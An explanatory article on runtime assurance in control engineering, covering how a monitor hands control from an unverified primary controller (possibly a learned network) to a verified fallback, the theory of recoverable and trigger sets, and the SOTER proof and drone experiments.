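# Recoverability in runtime assurance: whether a system can return to a safe state after its primary controller fails

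## Runtime assurance: an unverified controller, a trusted fallback and a monitor

Runtime assurance is a control engineering method for operating a machine under a controller that nobody has proved safe. A monitor switches control to a second, simpler controller when the machine comes too close to danger. Engineers have built such systems for aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the method is becoming the dominant way of enforcing safety in autonomous machines outside the laboratory.

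The method works only if the second controller can return the machine to a safe state from wherever the first one has left it. This property is called recoverability. Defining it exactly requires a few concepts from control theory, introduced here with a car as the example.

### A car and its control loop

*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) uses the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car must stop before the crossing whenever a pedestrian intends to use it. Its speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, and its acceleration is between −8 (the hardest braking available) and 2 metres per second squared.

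The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the commands still to come, determines how it will move. For the car two numbers will do: the distance *d* to the crossing and the speed *v*. A controller is a rule that takes the state and returns a command, here an acceleration *a*. Control engineers call the machine that carries out the command the plant. If the car holds the acceleration *a* for a short time *dt*, its new state is

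*v*′ = *v* + *a*·*dt*  and  *d*′ = *d* − *v*·*dt* − ½·*a*·*dt*².

At 9 m/s and full acceleration, for example, the car reaches 9.2 m/s and moves 0.91 m closer to the crossing in a tenth of a second. Sensors then measure the new state, the controller computes the next command from it, and the cycle repeats. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, and most safety properties are properties of the whole loop. Whether the car stops before the crossing, for instance, depends on its controller as well as the car itself.

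No controller can exceed the limits of the hardware. At full braking from speed *v*, the car needs *v*²/16 metres to stop, which is 6.25 m at top speed.

### The three components and one control cycle

Runtime assurance splits the controller's job between a primary controller and a fallback. The primary controller drives the car nearly all the time and can be arbitrarily complicated. It might be a neural network trained for a smooth and quick ride, or a human. The fallback controller does one simple thing reliably, which in the car is to apply the brakes fully. The monitor sits between these two controllers and the plant, and selects which command reaches the plant. Hobbs and colleagues divide the monitor into a boundary monitor that detects a coming violation and decision logic that selects the command.

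*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, describes a design in which engineers certify the fallback and the monitor before deployment but leave the primary controller uncertified. The engineering firm Barron Associates (2014) made the same division in work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and called the whole system fully certified even though its most capable component is not.

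The monitor repeats its check once every sampling period *dt*. Suppose *dt* is 0.1 seconds, and the sensors put the car 7.5 m from the crossing at 10 m/s. The primary controller proposes to hold that speed. Before the command reaches the car, the monitor computes where it would lead: 6.5 m from the crossing, still at 10 m/s. Braking from there would take 6.25 m, so the monitor lets the command pass. A tick later the primary controller proposes the same thing again. Now the predicted distance is 5.5 m, too short to stop in, and the monitor discards the command and hands over. The fallback controller brakes from 6.5 m, and the car comes to rest 25 cm short of the crossing. (An actual design would keep a buffer for sensor error and slow brakes.)

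Hobbs and colleagues write this cycle as a short algorithm. Let *x* be the current state, *u* the command that the primary controller proposes, *F*(*x*, *u*) the state one tick later, and *S* a set of states, fixed in advance, in which the fallback can be trusted. If *F*(*x*, *u*) lies in *S*, the monitor sends *u* to the plant; otherwise it sends the fallback's command. The test does not depend on how the primary controller chose *u*, so the controller's inner workings can go unverified.

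Control also has to return to the primary controller at some point. In an unlatched design, the primary controller takes over again as soon as the warning condition clears, which may be one tick later. The two controllers can then alternate rapidly. This is called chatter, and it wears out actuators and unsettles passengers. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, for example that a fixed time has passed or a human operator has approved the switch.

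The literature has no settled vocabulary for runtime assurance or its parts. Hobbs and colleagues give a long list of names for the idea and note that engineers have independently reinvented it many times. Other papers add their own terms.

| Term | Other names |
|---|---|
| Primary controller | advanced, complex, nominal, unverified or performance controller; experimental control module; sometimes baseline controller |
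| Fallback controller | backup, safety, safe, recovery, reversionary or verified controller; baseline controller in Phan and colleagues |
| Monitor | decision module, decision logic, safety monitor, watchdog, RTA monitor |
| The whole arrangement | run time assurance (RTA), Simplex architecture, sandboxing, safety filter, shield |

The term "baseline controller" is ambiguous because some authors use it for the primary controller and others for the fallback. "Recovery controller" and "reversionary controller" can also mean different things. A recovery controller gets the machine out of danger and returns control to the primary controller as soon as possible, whereas a reversionary controller takes over for the rest of the task and performs it less well than the primary controller would.

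### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s for a different purpose. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because replacing it was too risky. In one anecdote, a line manager refuses to install a research department's method for improving a plant's yield because the last person to modify the control code had brought the whole process down.

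Having several computers vote on each output, the usual protection against failure, did not help. Sha and colleagues call this difficulty the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails. The group solved this by no longer requiring identical outputs. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the plant within the same safety requirements, and a trusted safety unit can then stand between the new software and the devices it controls. The group demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum (a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving). They invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any application-level bugs they liked, and these changes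 could improve the balancing but not worsen it.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a chip-making process, plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition. Lui Sha then summed up the principle in the title of a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, reads the article as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

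*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this design in its simplest form with a sorting program. In the example, a programmer has verified a slow sorting routine but cannot verify a fast one. The programmer runs the fast one anyway, with a guard that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. If the fast routine finishes on time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, the program uses its result. Otherwise, the slow routine sorts the items.

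Control is harder than sorting for two reasons. First, as Sha points out, a monitor often cannot tell whether a steering or braking command is correct, so it has to test the state that the command would produce. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. Second, a car cannot undo its motion, so its fallback controller has to start from the state that the primary controller produced, and recovery from that state may already be impossible. When the fast sorting routine fails, only time is lost, because the slow routine still has all the items.

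Aviation took up the pattern early. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has new and elaborate normal flight software and a secondary controller derived from control laws that had flown on the 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the flight conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. Another example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to fit to F-16 fighters in 2014. The primary controller is the pilot, and the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

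Most of the current interest comes from machine learning, which has since supplied a new kind of primary controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) designs fallbacks for systems whose primary controller may be a learned one; the monitor predicts the next state from a model and switches to the fallback if the prediction is unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that incorporate foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. The fallback is more important in these systems. In 1995, Sha and colleagues expected operators to relax some of the runtime checks as a new component proved reliable. A large neural network may never prove reliable enough for that, so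 its fallback has to be good enough for the whole life of the machine.

The original design deals with faulty software, but Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the dynamics for which engineers built the fallback. For example, a fallback that counts on braking at 8 m/s² is no longer trustworthy in a car with worn brakes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the architecture also adds cost, extra parts that can fail and more openings for an attacker. They advise against using it where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can exhaustively verify the primary controller.

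### Switching and filtering

Simplex switches between controllers, so at any moment the plant receives either the primary controller's command or the fallback's. Another family of designs modifies the primary controller's command instead. The main technique, active set invariance filtering, solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle to find, among all commands that satisfy a safety constraint, the one closest to the primary controller's.

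The car shows the difference. Let *m* = *d* − *v*²/16 be the margin, the distance left over after an emergency stop. The margin shrinks at the rate *v*(1 + *a*/8), so it holds steady under full braking and shrinks fastest under full acceleration. A typical constraint, known as a barrier constraint, allows the margin to shrink only in proportion to its size:

*v*(1 + *a*/8) ≤ *k*·*m*.

Suppose *k* = 1 per second and the primary controller commands a constant 10 m/s. The constraint has no effect until the margin falls below 10 m, which happens 16.25 m from the crossing. If the car is still doing 10 m/s at 15 m, the filter requires gentle braking of 1 m/s². The switching monitor described earlier would not intervene until 6.5 m, when it would apply the brakes in full.

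Hobbs and colleagues simulated a switching design and a filter on an object accelerating towards an obstacle. The filter intervened more gradually, which passengers would prefer, but it kept the object slightly further from the limit. They also describe the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech that runs control code sent in by outside users and relies on a filter to keep the robots from colliding. But a filter has to compute gradients and solve an optimisation problem on board, and someone must first find a suitable constraint, which is difficult for complicated machines. Some filters need no fallback controller. Others build their constraint from the predicted path of a fallback, and their safety, like that of every switching design, depends on what the fallback can do from the current state.

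### Safe sets and forward invariance

The safe set contains every state that currently violates no safety requirement. For the car, these are the states in which it has not entered the crossing. A system in the safe set may be unable to stay there. For example, a car 2 m from the crossing and approaching at 10 m/s is still in the safe set, but it cannot brake hard enough to stop in time.

What a designer wants is a set that the system will not leave. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if the system, once inside, stays inside for good; Adhikary and Dey speak of trajectories that remain confined within the region where they start. The states in which the car has at least *v*²/16 metres left form such a set under full braking, because every metre travelled reduces the remaining stopping distance by a metre too. Under a controller that holds the speed constant, the same set is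 not forward invariant, and the car drives straight out of it. It makes no sense, then, to call a set forward invariant without naming the controller. (Terminology varies here as well: Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for a forward-invariant part of it.)

The monitor must hand over control while the state is still in the fallback's recoverable set, the set of states from which the fallback reaches its target without a violation on the way. If the monitor waited for the car to leave the safe set, the car would already be on the crossing at handover. How much earlier the monitor must act depends on the brakes, the time between checks and how far the primary controller can move the car in that time.

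## Safe states and recoverable states

Three nested sets of states determine when a handover will succeed. The outermost is the safe set, *S*, which contains the fallback's recoverable set, *R*. The innermost is the trigger set, *T*. The monitor leaves the primary controller in charge while the state is in *T* and hands over to the fallback once the state is outside it.

When the car is travelling at its top speed of 10 m/s, with full braking as the fallback, it is in *S* at any distance short of the crossing and in *R* if it has at least 6.25 m left. If the monitor checks the state every tenth of a second, *T* starts at 7.25 m, because the car covers a metre between checks.

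*R* lies within *S* by definition, because the fallback's whole path must be safe and that path begins at the current state. *T* must lie within *R* because the primary controller is unverified. The primary controller may issue its worst available command in any state where it has control, and the fallback must still be able to recover afterwards. A state therefore belongs in *T* only if it is in *R* and every command available to the primary controller leads to a state in *R*.

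The dangerous states are those in *S* but outside *R*, such as when the car is 2 m from the crossing at 10 m/s. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) also consider requirements on the order of events, such as a machine completing its tasks in a fixed sequence. Position and speed are then not enough to tell whether a state is safe, so their method adds a record of what the system has done so far.

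### A worked example

A system with a single number as its state shows how far apart *S* and *R* can be. Let *x* be a deviation from the desired value, such as the lean of a balancing rod, and let it change from one tick to the next by the rule

*x*(*k*+1) = 1.48·*x*(*k*) + *u*(*k*).

If nothing opposes it, the deviation *x* grows by 48% per tick. The safe set is |*x*| ≤ 1. The actuator's push *u* is limited to |*u*| ≤ 0.3, and the fallback pushes towards zero with as much of that as it needs.

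For a positive *x*, full effort produces 1.48*x* − 0.3 at the next tick. This is smaller than *x* only if 0.48*x* is less than 0.3, that is, if *x* is below 0.3/0.48 = 0.625. At 0.625 the growth and the push cancel exactly. Starting from 0.5, the fallback brings the state to 0.44, 0.351, 0.220 and 0.025, and then to zero. Starting from 0.7, it applies full effort at every tick and the state runs

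0.736, 0.789, 0.868, 0.985, 1.158.

The system leaves *S* only on the fifth tick, but its exit was already unavoidable at 0.7. No other controller with the same actuator could have prevented it, because any weaker push leaves the state further out at the next tick. More than a third of the safe set is unrecoverable in this sense.

If the growth factor is 1.08 instead of 1.48, the balance point moves to 0.3/0.08 = 3.75, far outside *S*. Even from the edge of *S*, at *x* = 1, the fallback brings the state to 0.78, 0.542, 0.286 and 0.009 in four steps. Every safe state is recoverable, so *R* and *S* coincide. Only how fast the deviation grows has changed, while the actuator and the safety requirement are the same.

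### Reaction delay

These figures assume that the fallback acts as soon as it is needed. But measuring, computing and switching take time, during which the primary controller's commands still reach the plant. Suppose the primary controller can push outward by up to 0.1 per step. With one step of delay, the worst state reachable from *x* before the fallback acts is 1.48*x* + 0.1. This must not exceed 0.625, so *x* can be at most 0.525/1.48 = 0.355. With two steps of delay, the state after the first step must not exceed 0.355, so the limit falls to 0.255/1.48 = 0.172. For each further step of delay, the new limit is the previous limit minus 0.1, all divided by 1.48.

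| Steps of delay | Limit of *T*, growth factor 1.48 | Limit of *T*, growth factor 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.536 |
| 4 | no states left | 0.404 |

With four steps of delay, the faster system has no trigger set, because even from *x* = 0 the primary controller could drive the state to 0.791 before the fallback took over. The slower system has no trigger set once the delay reaches eight steps. Delay affects the car less than either system, because at constant speed each extra tenth of a second adds the same one metre of travel.

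The limit of 0.1 must be enforced separately, because an unverified controller may not stay within it. Hobbs and colleagues describe clamping, in which a simple function between the controller and the plant keeps commands within a permitted range. Without a clamp, the primary controller might use the actuator's full 0.3. One step of delay would then limit *T* to 0.220, and two steps would leave it empty.

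*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) derives its switching rule in the same way for flocks of robots and for small power grids. Its monitors shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change in one control period from its current value. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) shrinks the set of admissible states by a cruder margin, the most that each variable can change in one step from any admissible state. A uniform margin is easy to check but excludes some safe states. In the scalar example, the largest one-step change anywhere in *R* is 0.4, at its edge. Subtracting 0.4 everywhere would limit *T* to 0.225, although 0.355 is safe.

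To prevent chatter, Mehmood and colleagues also make the test for returning control stricter than the test for taking it away, by checking several steps ahead. With a two-step test in the scalar example, the monitor would take control at 0.355 but return it only at 0.172.

Loss of communication between machines has a similar effect. *Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (2018) considers agents that can avoid each other only by coordinating, and calculates the states in which they can safely be out of contact. This set of states shrinks as the time without contact increases. In one two-agent example, it stopped shrinking after 29 steps, so agents in the remaining states could safely stay out of contact for any length of time. The scalar system has no such states, because its deviation keeps growing.

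### Monitors that accept states outside the recoverable set

Some monitors leave the primary controller in charge in states from which an immediate handover would fail. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs by their "filter-inactive set", the counterpart of *T*, which contains the states in which the filter leaves the primary controller's command unchanged. In model predictive shielding, the monitor simulates one tick of the primary controller followed by the fallback, and accepts the command if the simulated path is safe and ends in the target. Another design, gatekeeper, tries many switching times and accepts the command if any of them works. It therefore accepts the command in every state where shielding does, and also in states from which only a later switch works.

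The choice between shielding and gatekeeper can determine whether a machine finishes its task. In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to get through a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept along it at 3 m/s. The fallback drove the robot into a side pocket. Under shielding, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. Under gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket for one pass, then left and reached the goal. The primary controller controlled the robot for 87.5% of the steps under gatekeeper and 55.3% under shielding.

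This requires a stronger assumption. If a state is recoverable only after two more seconds of the primary controller, safety depends on that controller behaving for those two seconds as it did in the simulation. Abate, Feron and Coogan avoid this assumption. Their monitor requests a sequence of future commands from the primary controller that leads back to the region where the fallback is trusted, then checks the sequence and stores it. If the primary controller later fails to supply another valid sequence, the monitor runs the stored one to its end and then starts the fallback. The stored commands are then the first part of the fallback, so *T* again lies within *R*, provided that *R* is computed for the stored commands and the original fallback together.

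### One fallback and the viability kernel

*R* is always defined for a particular fallback, whereas the viability kernel contains every state from which at least one admissible control strategy can keep the system safe forever. No fallback can keep the system safe if it starts outside the kernel. Roboticists call states outside the kernel inevitable collision states, a term that *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) traces to Fraichard and Asama. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines them for aircraft as states from which every path the aircraft can fly eventually meets the terrain.

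Some fallbacks can keep the system safe from every state in the kernel. Hobbs and colleagues calculate the kernel for a spacecraft moving straight towards an object, with a maximum acceleration of 1 in suitable units. It consists of the states in which the square of the approach speed is at most twice the distance to the object. Full thrust away from the object keeps the spacecraft inside this set, so no other manoeuvre could keep it safe from more states. Full braking also keeps the car safe from every state in its kernel.

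A poor fallback can leave almost no state recoverable. In the scalar example with growth factor 1.48, an engineer might choose the gentle rule *u* = −0.3*x*, which stays within the actuator's limit everywhere in *S*. The state then follows 1.48*x* − 0.3*x* = 1.18*x* and grows by 18% per tick. From 0.5 it goes to 0.59, 0.696, 0.822, 0.969 and 1.144. Zero is the only recoverable state under this rule, while full effort recovers everything below 0.625. A better controller could have recovered the state at the start, but after two ticks it has passed 0.625 and no controller can.

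A fallback can also be strong enough to keep a vehicle safe and still make the wrong manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a vehicle moving at constant speed near a wall, with a fallback that always turns in the same direction as tightly as possible. A vehicle travelling parallel to the wall needs no clearance if the fallback turns it away from the wall, but needs a clearance of twice its tightest turning radius if the fallback turns it towards the wall. Even a vehicle heading directly away from the wall needs a clearance of one turning radius, because the fallback brings it round in a circle. In all these cases the vehicle could have avoided the wall by driving straight on.

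One remedy is to give the monitor several fallbacks. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) test this in *Policy Library CBF* on a vehicle approaching a round obstacle at 2 m/s, with three manoeuvres: stop, swerve to one side, or swerve to the other. They compare the states from which each manoeuvre avoids the obstacle with the computed viability kernel. Replacing one manoeuvre with another adds some recoverable states and removes others, but a monitor that can use all three can recover from any state from which at least one of them works.

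Their hospital simulation shows how much recovery can depend on the available manoeuvres. A delivery robot meets stretchers that fill a narrow corridor and move at 3 m/s. Stopping leaves the robot in their path, and retreating along the corridor only postpones the collision because the robot's speed limit is 2.85 m/s. It can avoid the collision by entering a side room. Over 100 test cases, the system that could generate room-entry manoeuvres reached its goal in 86, while the best of the systems whose only fallback was to retrace the route did so in 14.

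A good fallback helps only if the monitor selects it in time. In the same tests, two other systems with several fallbacks chose whichever one required the smallest change to the primary controller's current command. One system reached the goal in none of the 100 cases, and the other in only one. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues observe that this rule tends to favor restrictive constraints, which leave little room to act when conditions change. Their system picks the fallback that leaves the widest range of commands available.

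They also prove a condition under which a finite list is sufficient. Suppose some strategy would keep the robot at least a distance *γ* from every obstacle over the planning period, and some manoeuvre on the list stays within *δ* of that strategy's path. The listed manoeuvre then keeps a clearance of at least *γ* − *δ*, so it is safe whenever *δ* is smaller than *γ*. For example, if the ideal escape clears the obstacles by 50 cm, a listed manoeuvre that stays within 30 cm of it clears them by at least 20 cm. When the ideal escape has less clearance, the list needs more closely spaced manoeuvres to meet this condition.

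External conditions can change *R* as well. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, study a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path on a pavement. The states from which a given fallback can recover the robot differ between sharp left-hand and sharp right-hand bends. If the robot may meet both bends while recovering, its state must be recoverable on each. If several fallbacks are available, only one needs to be able to recover the robot, but the monitor must record which one so that it hands over to the right fallback.

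### Staying safe and returning to a target

Authors use "recoverable" in two senses. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, a state is recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the plant safe from then on. Kim, Menon and colleagues also require the system to arrive somewhere. Let *φ*(*t*, *x*) be the state that the fallback reaches after time *t* when it starts from *x*, let *B* be the target set and let *H* be the time allowed. Then

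*R* = { *x* : *φ*(*t*, *x*) is in *S* for all *t* from 0 to *H*, and *φ*(*H*, *x*) is in *B* }.

The target *B* must lie within *S* and be forward invariant under the fallback. A system that reaches such a target stays safe forever, so every state recoverable in this second sense is also recoverable in the first.

A system that can stay safe indefinitely cannot always recover. In the scalar example at exactly *x* = 0.625, full effort holds the state in place, so the system stays in *S* but never gets closer to zero. Since that point is outside the trigger set, the primary controller would never regain control. Just inside the boundary, the system returns slowly. Under full effort, its distance from 0.625 grows by 48% per tick, so it takes twelve ticks to come within 0.1 of zero from 0.62, compared with four from 0.5. A deadline for recovery would therefore exclude some states that are recoverable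 without one.

The appropriate safe state depends on the machine. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a ground vehicle can stop, an aircraft that cannot hover can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can settle into a safe orbit. The target may be much smaller than the machine's normal operating region. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) consider a spacecraft that must keep its line of sight within a maximum angle. Its limited torque makes it difficult to find a large set that is provably forward invariant, so they verify a small one. They let the spacecraft operate outside this set as long as the fallback can bring it back without exceeding the angle, despite any disturbance within known bounds. On a laboratory test platform, a person with a joystick served as the primary controller.

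A weaker test drops the target and checks only whether the fallback keeps the system safe for a limited time. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues use this test because a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves often has no target that it can certify in advance. They check 7.2 seconds ahead in the hospital simulation, and they state that passing the test does not establish safety for all future time. For instance, in the scalar example, a state that starts at 0.7 stays within *S* for four ticks, so a monitor that checked four ticks ahead would accept it even though the system cannot recover from there.

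*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) deals with this problem in a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It defines a property called safeability, under which an advisory that is safe only for a limited time is acceptable if a follow-up advisory at the end of that time can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The follow-up may be stronger than the first advisory or reverse its direction.

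## Why the primary controller need not be verified

Engineers do not know how to verify some of the controllers they would most like to use. For example, DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They test each requirement and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, because untested code may contain an unintended function. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a Collins Aerospace presentation, points out that this method fails for neural networks. No part of a network's code traces back to a requirement, since the network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training. Measuring coverage does not help either, because an ordinary network performs the same arithmetic on every input and a single test can exercise all of its code.

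Mathematical proof is an alternative to testing, but it requires an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody can specify which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues write that this lack of specifications and the size of the networks are severe obstacles to verifying foundation models directly.

Learned controllers also change after deployment. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, warn that retraining a model for new conditions can make it worse in conditions it used to handle, which may invalidate the earlier test evidence. Engineers have to repeat the tests to find out whether this has happened. According to Cofer, the standards body ASTM wanted its 2017 standard on runtime assurance to let operators of unmanned aircraft keep developing the complex software without recertifying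 the whole vehicle. That is reasonable only if the vehicle's safety does not depend on what the software does.

### The argument and its conditions

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) observes that, because of inertia, even an attacker with complete control of a machine needs time to push it from a safe state to an unsafe one. A monitor that checks often enough can therefore act before the machine becomes unsafe, whoever or whatever is issuing the commands.

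Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) turn this observation into a theorem in their paper on SOTER, a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies a primary controller, a fallback and two nested sets of states, and the compiler generates the monitor. The outer set, *φ*safe in the paper, must lie within the safe set, and the fallback must be able to keep the system in *φ*safe for ever. The recoverable set *R* has both properties, so it can serve as the outer set. The inner set, *φ*safer in the paper, is written *Q* below.

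Let Reach(*x*, *c*, *t*) be the set of all states that the system can pass through up to time *t* if it starts at *x* under controller *c*. An asterisk in place of *c* stands for any commands whatever. The theorem has five conditions:

- Timing: the monitor runs once every *dt*, and each controller runs at least that often.
- Outputs: both controllers send their commands to the same outputs.
- Safety: Reach(*R*, fallback, ∞) ⊆ *R*. Under the fallback, the system never leaves *R*.
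- Liveness: from every state in *R*, the fallback brings the system within some finite time to a point from which it stays in *Q* for at least *dt*.
- Margin: Reach(*Q*, \*, 2*dt*) ⊆ *R*. No sequence of commands can take the system from *Q* out of *R* within two sampling periods.

If the primary controller is in charge and Reach(*x*, \*, 2*dt*) is not wholly inside *R*, the monitor hands control to the fallback. If the fallback is in charge and the state is in *Q*, the monitor returns control to the primary controller. Otherwise, the same controller stays in charge. Desai and colleagues consider the rule for returning control their main addition, because most earlier designs specified only how to take control away.

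### The induction

The theorem is that the system never leaves *R*. The proof, in the extended version, *SOTER* (2018), is by induction over the monitor's checks. It uses a slightly stronger property: at every moment, either the fallback is in charge and the state is in *R*, or the primary controller is in charge and no commands could take the system out of *R* within the next *dt*. The proof assumes this property holds when the system starts, then considers four cases at each check.

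If the fallback is in charge and stays in charge, the safety condition keeps the state in *R*.

The monitor returns control to the primary controller only if the state is in *Q*. By the margin condition, nothing the primary controller does can then take the system out of *R* within 2*dt*, and the monitor checks again after *dt*.

If the primary controller keeps control after a check, the monitor has just established that no commands can take the system out of *R* within 2*dt*. The next check comes one period later, so at that point the system still cannot leave *R* for at least one more period.

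When the monitor takes control from the primary controller, the system may be close to the edge of *R*. But the property held just before this check, so the system cannot leave *R* within the next *dt*. The fallback runs at least once in that time, and the safety condition applies from then on.

The last case explains why the monitor looks two periods ahead. One period may pass before the next check, and another before the fallback gets processor time. At top speed, the car from the earlier examples needs 6.25 m to stop and covers 2 m in two periods of a tenth of a second, so the primary controller keeps control only if at least 8.25 m remain. Suppose a check finds the car 8.30 m from the crossing. The primary controller stays in charge until the next check, when the car is 7.30 m away and the monitor switches to the fallback. If the fallback has to wait a full period, it starts braking at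 6.30 m and stops the car 0.05 m before the crossing. The earlier limit of 7.25 m assumed that the fallback acts at once.

The induction does not use the liveness condition, which only ensures that the primary controller gets control back. The car's fallback violates this condition. If braking starts with exactly 6.25 m left, the car stops safely at the edge of the crossing, and the monitor never returns control.

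### What the proof assumes about the primary controller

The proof represents the primary controller only by the asterisk, so the result holds for a neural network, an updated version of that network, a version with a bug, or an attacker who has replaced it. The proof needs only the set of commands that can reach the plant, such as the car's range of −8 to 2 metres per second squared, which a clamp can enforce. Desai and colleagues note that a designer could make the monitor less cautious by replacing the asterisk with the primary controller's actual behaviour. The primary controller would then no longer be a black box, and the proof would have to be checked again after every update.

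In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley centre use the theorem prover PVS to check an argument of the same kind by computer. They prove a general rule that the whole system is safe if three conditions hold. First, the system starts in a safe state that suits one of the two controllers. Second, while the primary controller runs under the monitor, the system stays safe, and a handover condition *G* holds whenever the monitor's condition fails. Third, the fallback keeps the system safe from every state that satisfies *G*. In their example, a vehicle accelerates towards a wall, and they assume only that the primary controller keeps the acceleration positive and within a fixed limit. Attempting the proof also showed them how often the monitor had to check.

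A companion paper by Slagel, White and colleagues, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, adds a rule for returning control and applies the method to three drone operations. In one, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular airspace while following a route that an AI system may have generated. When the drone leaves an inner circle, the fallback turns it to face the centre and then flies it straight back. The proof requires the ring between the two circles to be as wide as the distance the drone can cover between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. The paper's rule about regaining normal operation is weaker than SOTER's liveness condition, because it establishes that at least one possible run leads back to states where the primary controller may take over, whereas SOTER requires this of every run.

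### The drone experiments

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone that patrols a city. They simplified the task by fixing all obstacles at known positions and leaving out wind. Without protection, the drone's standard autopilot software and a controller trained on data both flew well most of the time, but the autopilot cut corners at speed and overshot into obstacles, and the trained controller sometimes strayed far from a figure-of-eight course.

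The protected drone had three pairs of primary and fallback controllers. One pair followed the route, with the autopilot's controller as the primary. Another planned the route, using a planning algorithm in which the researchers had inserted bugs so that some routes ran through obstacles. The third managed the battery. Its fallback landed the drone, and its monitor switched to the fallback when the remaining charge, minus the most that any commands could use in 2*dt*, fell below the charge needed to land from maximum height. According to a second theorem, such modules remain safe in combination as long as no two control the same output.

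The battery module also shows how easily a designer can confuse *R* with the safe set. The paper defines *φ*safe for the battery as any charge above zero. Taken literally, this breaks the safety condition, since a drone at full height with 1% left cannot land. The handover test makes up for this by reserving enough charge to land. Control returns to the primary controller above 85% charge, and landing cannot raise the charge, so liveness depends on somebody recharging the drone.

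On a short course, the drone took an average of 10 seconds with the unprotected primary controller, 14 with runtime assurance and 24 with the fallback alone. In a simulated stress test, the drone flew to randomly chosen points for 104 hours and covered about 1,505 km. The primary controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. In 109 cases a fallback took over and averted a possible failure.

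The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash the monitor had switched correctly, but the operating system did not run the fallback in time for the drone to recover. If these cases are in addition to the 109, nearly a quarter of all handovers failed. The crashes do not contradict the theorem, because its timing condition did not hold. The simulation ran on ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee when a task will run. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would have prevented the crashes, but they did not test one. They also give no crash count for an unprotected drone over the same distance, so the experiment does not show how much safer the protection made the drone.

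In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues later ported the framework to the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robotics software, and simulated a surveillance task with several robots.

### A fallback that is wrong or fails together with the primary

The fallback must meet the requirements that the proof does not place on the primary controller. If the fallback cannot hold the system in *R*, the theorem does not apply. Desai and colleagues leave the proof of the safety condition to other tools, and in their experiments a program called FaSTrack generated the fallback for following the route. Cofer questions whether a monitor and a fallback for a learned component would be any easier to verify than the component itself.

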